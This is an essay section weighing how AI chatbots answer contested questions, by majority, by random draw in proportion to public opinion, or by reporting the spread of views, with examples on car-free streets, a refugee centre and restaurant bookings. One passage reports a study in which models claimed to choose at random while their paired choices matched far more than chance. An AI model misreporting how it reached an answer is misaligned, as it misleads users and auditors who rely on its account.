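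Developers could label each sampled answer. On the street question, the label might state that the model chose the view at random and that 42 of 100 residents hold it. This answers the charge of concealment, but if the label gave the shares of all the views, it would already report the spread, and the sampled answer would add only an arbitrary recommendation.

### Asking again and accounting for the answer

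Random answers also let users keep asking until they hear what they want. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a game of Twenty Questions in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes when a user asked whether the hidden object was relatively small. The user returned to the same point and repeated the question until the model answered no, on the 16th sample. The user continued from that answer, and the later replies pointed to a four-wheeled object for transporting people.

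On the street question, an opponent who asked three times would have an 80% chance of hearing their own view. If all 100 residents kept asking until the model agreed with them, they would need an average of three tries each, and everyone would keep the opinion they started with. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues liked this feature of multiple answers: "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

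A developer could prevent some of this by storing one sampled answer for each user and question, which would also keep the answer from changing over time. But users could still get a different answer by opening a second account or rewording the question. If the software treated every new wording as a new question, a trivial change could reverse the answer. Similarly, invisible changes to an image can alter the output of a deterministic image-restoration model that imitates random sampling.

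Someone investigating a harmful answer would also need to know whether it came from a fair draw, and the model's own account is unreliable. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested six models on five sets of prompts about social bias and looked at cases in which a model's responses to two paired prompts both included a claim to have chosen at random. Two fair coin tosses would match half the time. The models' choices matched more often than that in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt set, and 99.6% of the time in one of them.

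Separate software could make each draw and record it. One record wouldn't show that the procedure was fair, but an auditor could check thousands of them against the stated probabilities. Fixed answers aren't necessarily easier to account for, because chatbots already change without warning. Vasilyev identified three changes in the services during the month that shifted their judgements but were barely visible, if at all, in the interface. For example, both versions of Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5.

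### Harmful views and the limits of the range

The remaining objections are to drawing answers in proportion to public opinion. First, a proportional model expresses harmful views as often as people hold them. Suppose the city is considering a centre for refugees. Of 100 residents, 45 support it, 35 oppose it because of the cost and 20 oppose it because they hate the refugees' ethnic group. A proportional model would express ethnic hatred to one user in five.

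Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling only from a window of reasonable views, which can also exclude views for reasons such as safety. Requiring a minimum level of public support, such as 10%, wouldn't exclude the hateful view, because 20% of residents hold it. The developer would have to exclude it because of its content.

Before the ban, 55% of the model's replies opposed the centre. After it, 45 supporters and 35 opponents remain, so 56% of replies support the centre and 44% oppose it. The developer could instead count the 20 residents under the argument about cost. That would keep opposition at 55% but attribute to them an argument they didn't make. In either case, the developer's moral judgement determines which side most users hear.

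The window therefore requires some of the judgement that proportionality was meant to avoid. But someone who excludes ethnic hatred doesn't also have to decide whether the centre is worth its cost, and the draw can still determine how often each remaining view appears. A model that gave everyone the most common view would need a similar limit where hatred was popular. Neuman notes that people may accuse a model that resists prejudice of failing to represent human values. In his view, human preferences are evidence about what a model should do but not the final standard.

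A model that reports the spread of views can avoid most of this problem. It can say that a fifth of residents oppose the centre out of hostility to an ethnic group without endorsing that view or arguing for it. The developer still has to decide how much detail the model should include, but leaving out the hateful arguments doesn't change the reported shares.

### Choosing the reference population

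The second objection is that someone has to choose whose opinions count. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's share for an answer as a weighted sum:

share in the population = sum over groups of (group's weight × share within the group).

Suppose 20% of suburban commuters support the city's car-free streets, 10% are neutral and 70% oppose them. If commuters are included and make up a quarter of the reference population, the 48/10/42 split becomes 41/10/49. Opponents outnumber supporters once commuters make up more than about 11% of the population.

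A natural rule is to count the views of everyone a policy affects, but residents and commuters may disagree about who is affected. Deciding whose views to count is harder for a chatbot with users all over the world. Its answer to a question about abortion could reflect the views of people in the user's country, all the chatbot's users or all of humanity, and the share of people holding each view would differ between these populations.

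Smaller groups may fit a question better, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that figures for these groups often rest on fewer respondents. If a poll includes only 20 shopkeepers and they are evenly divided, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

This objection also applies to majority answers, often more strongly. If commuters made up a quarter of the population, a model that gave the most common view would switch from support to opposition for every user. With proportional sampling, the chance of hearing support would fall only from 48% to 41%. A model that reports the spread of views can give separate figures for residents and commuters, so nobody has to decide how much each group should count.

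### Questions without survey shares

Sorensen and colleagues also point out that many open-ended questions have no data on how often people give each answer. Nobody has polled the public, for example, on how a particular woman should tell her sister she can't come to the wedding. People could suggest thousands of replies, and the share of each would depend on how finely a pollster grouped them.

A developer could survey a sample of people and group their answers. OvertonBench did this, but it surveyed over a thousand people for just 60 questions, and chatbots receive a vast number of different questions. The developer could instead ask a model to estimate what share of people hold each view. The answers would then be proportional to the model's guesses about the public, and calling them representative would hide where the shares came from.

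### Four uses compared

The drawbacks of each kind of answer depend on what the user wants to do with it. The table lists the main drawback of each kind.

| Use | Average | Draw | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a survey | How divided people are | Most of the distribution, unless there are many draws | Links between one person's answers |
| Brainstorming | Distinct ideas | Every idea but one | Variety between users who get the same list |
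| Personal advice | A clear recommendation | Fit with the user's circumstances | A single recommendation |
| An agent that acts once | Often, any workable action | Predictability | The action itself, until someone chooses |

A researcher simulating a survey wants the distribution of answers, which both an average and a majority answer lose. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined national results in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey data. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. In one case the paper describes, the most common answer had a share of only 30%, but a directly prompted model concentrated on one option. The distance between the model's distribution and the real one was 0.169, where zero is a perfect match. Averaging several predicted distributions reduced the distance to 0.019.

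If a model simulates many respondents and each one answers a whole questionnaire, a researcher can see whether the people who want car-free streets also want a parking charge. A list of the share of people who hold each view doesn't show this. But the method works only if the simulated respondents are realistic, and in the tests by Jang and colleagues, their answers matched real survey results less well than the shares the model gave when asked for them directly.

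For brainstorming, proportional answers have little value because popular ideas are often clichés. In tests of repetition, about nine in ten of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, so if 30 pupils each asked for one, about 27 would get a river even though the model was sampling at random. A list of different ideas helps a single pupil more, but if the whole class gets the same list, many may still choose the same item. Giving users different lists makes sense here, and the inconsistency does little harm because no one relies on a metaphor being correct.

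Someone who wants personal advice needs an answer that fits their own situation. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching a population's views doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user. The manager in the earlier example wonders whether to tell the team about a fear of layoffs. Nine people in ten would hide it, so a proportional model would advise one manager in ten to admit it. It would pick that manager at random, regardless of whether their team already suspected the truth.

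The model could instead give the main reasons on each side, ask about the team, and then make a recommendation. Interviews by Swoopes and colleagues suggest that people may welcome several answers when they ask for advice, but only four participants had that kind of question. One of the four complained that the suggestions conflicted, and another found the answers vague.

An AI acting on someone's behalf can't always offer several options. Suppose it has to book a restaurant for ten people, six of whom want Thai food and four Italian. No booking is an average of the two preferences. If the AI follows the majority, four people are disappointed. If it follows the preference of one person chosen at random, it books the Italian restaurant 40% of the time, and an average of 4.8 people are disappointed. The extra disappointment may be justified if the group eats together every week, because the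 minority then sometimes gets its choice, but it is harder to justify for a single dinner.

When a mistake would be serious, as with deleting files or sending money, unpredictability is itself a drawback. Sorensen and colleagues say that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Testing may also miss a rare harmful action. If an agent takes such an action in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 independent tests. The agent could report the options and wait for the user to choose, which takes time but lets the person who bears the consequences decide. If no one is available and the action can't wait, a fixed rule that the user approved in advance is more predictable than a random choice.
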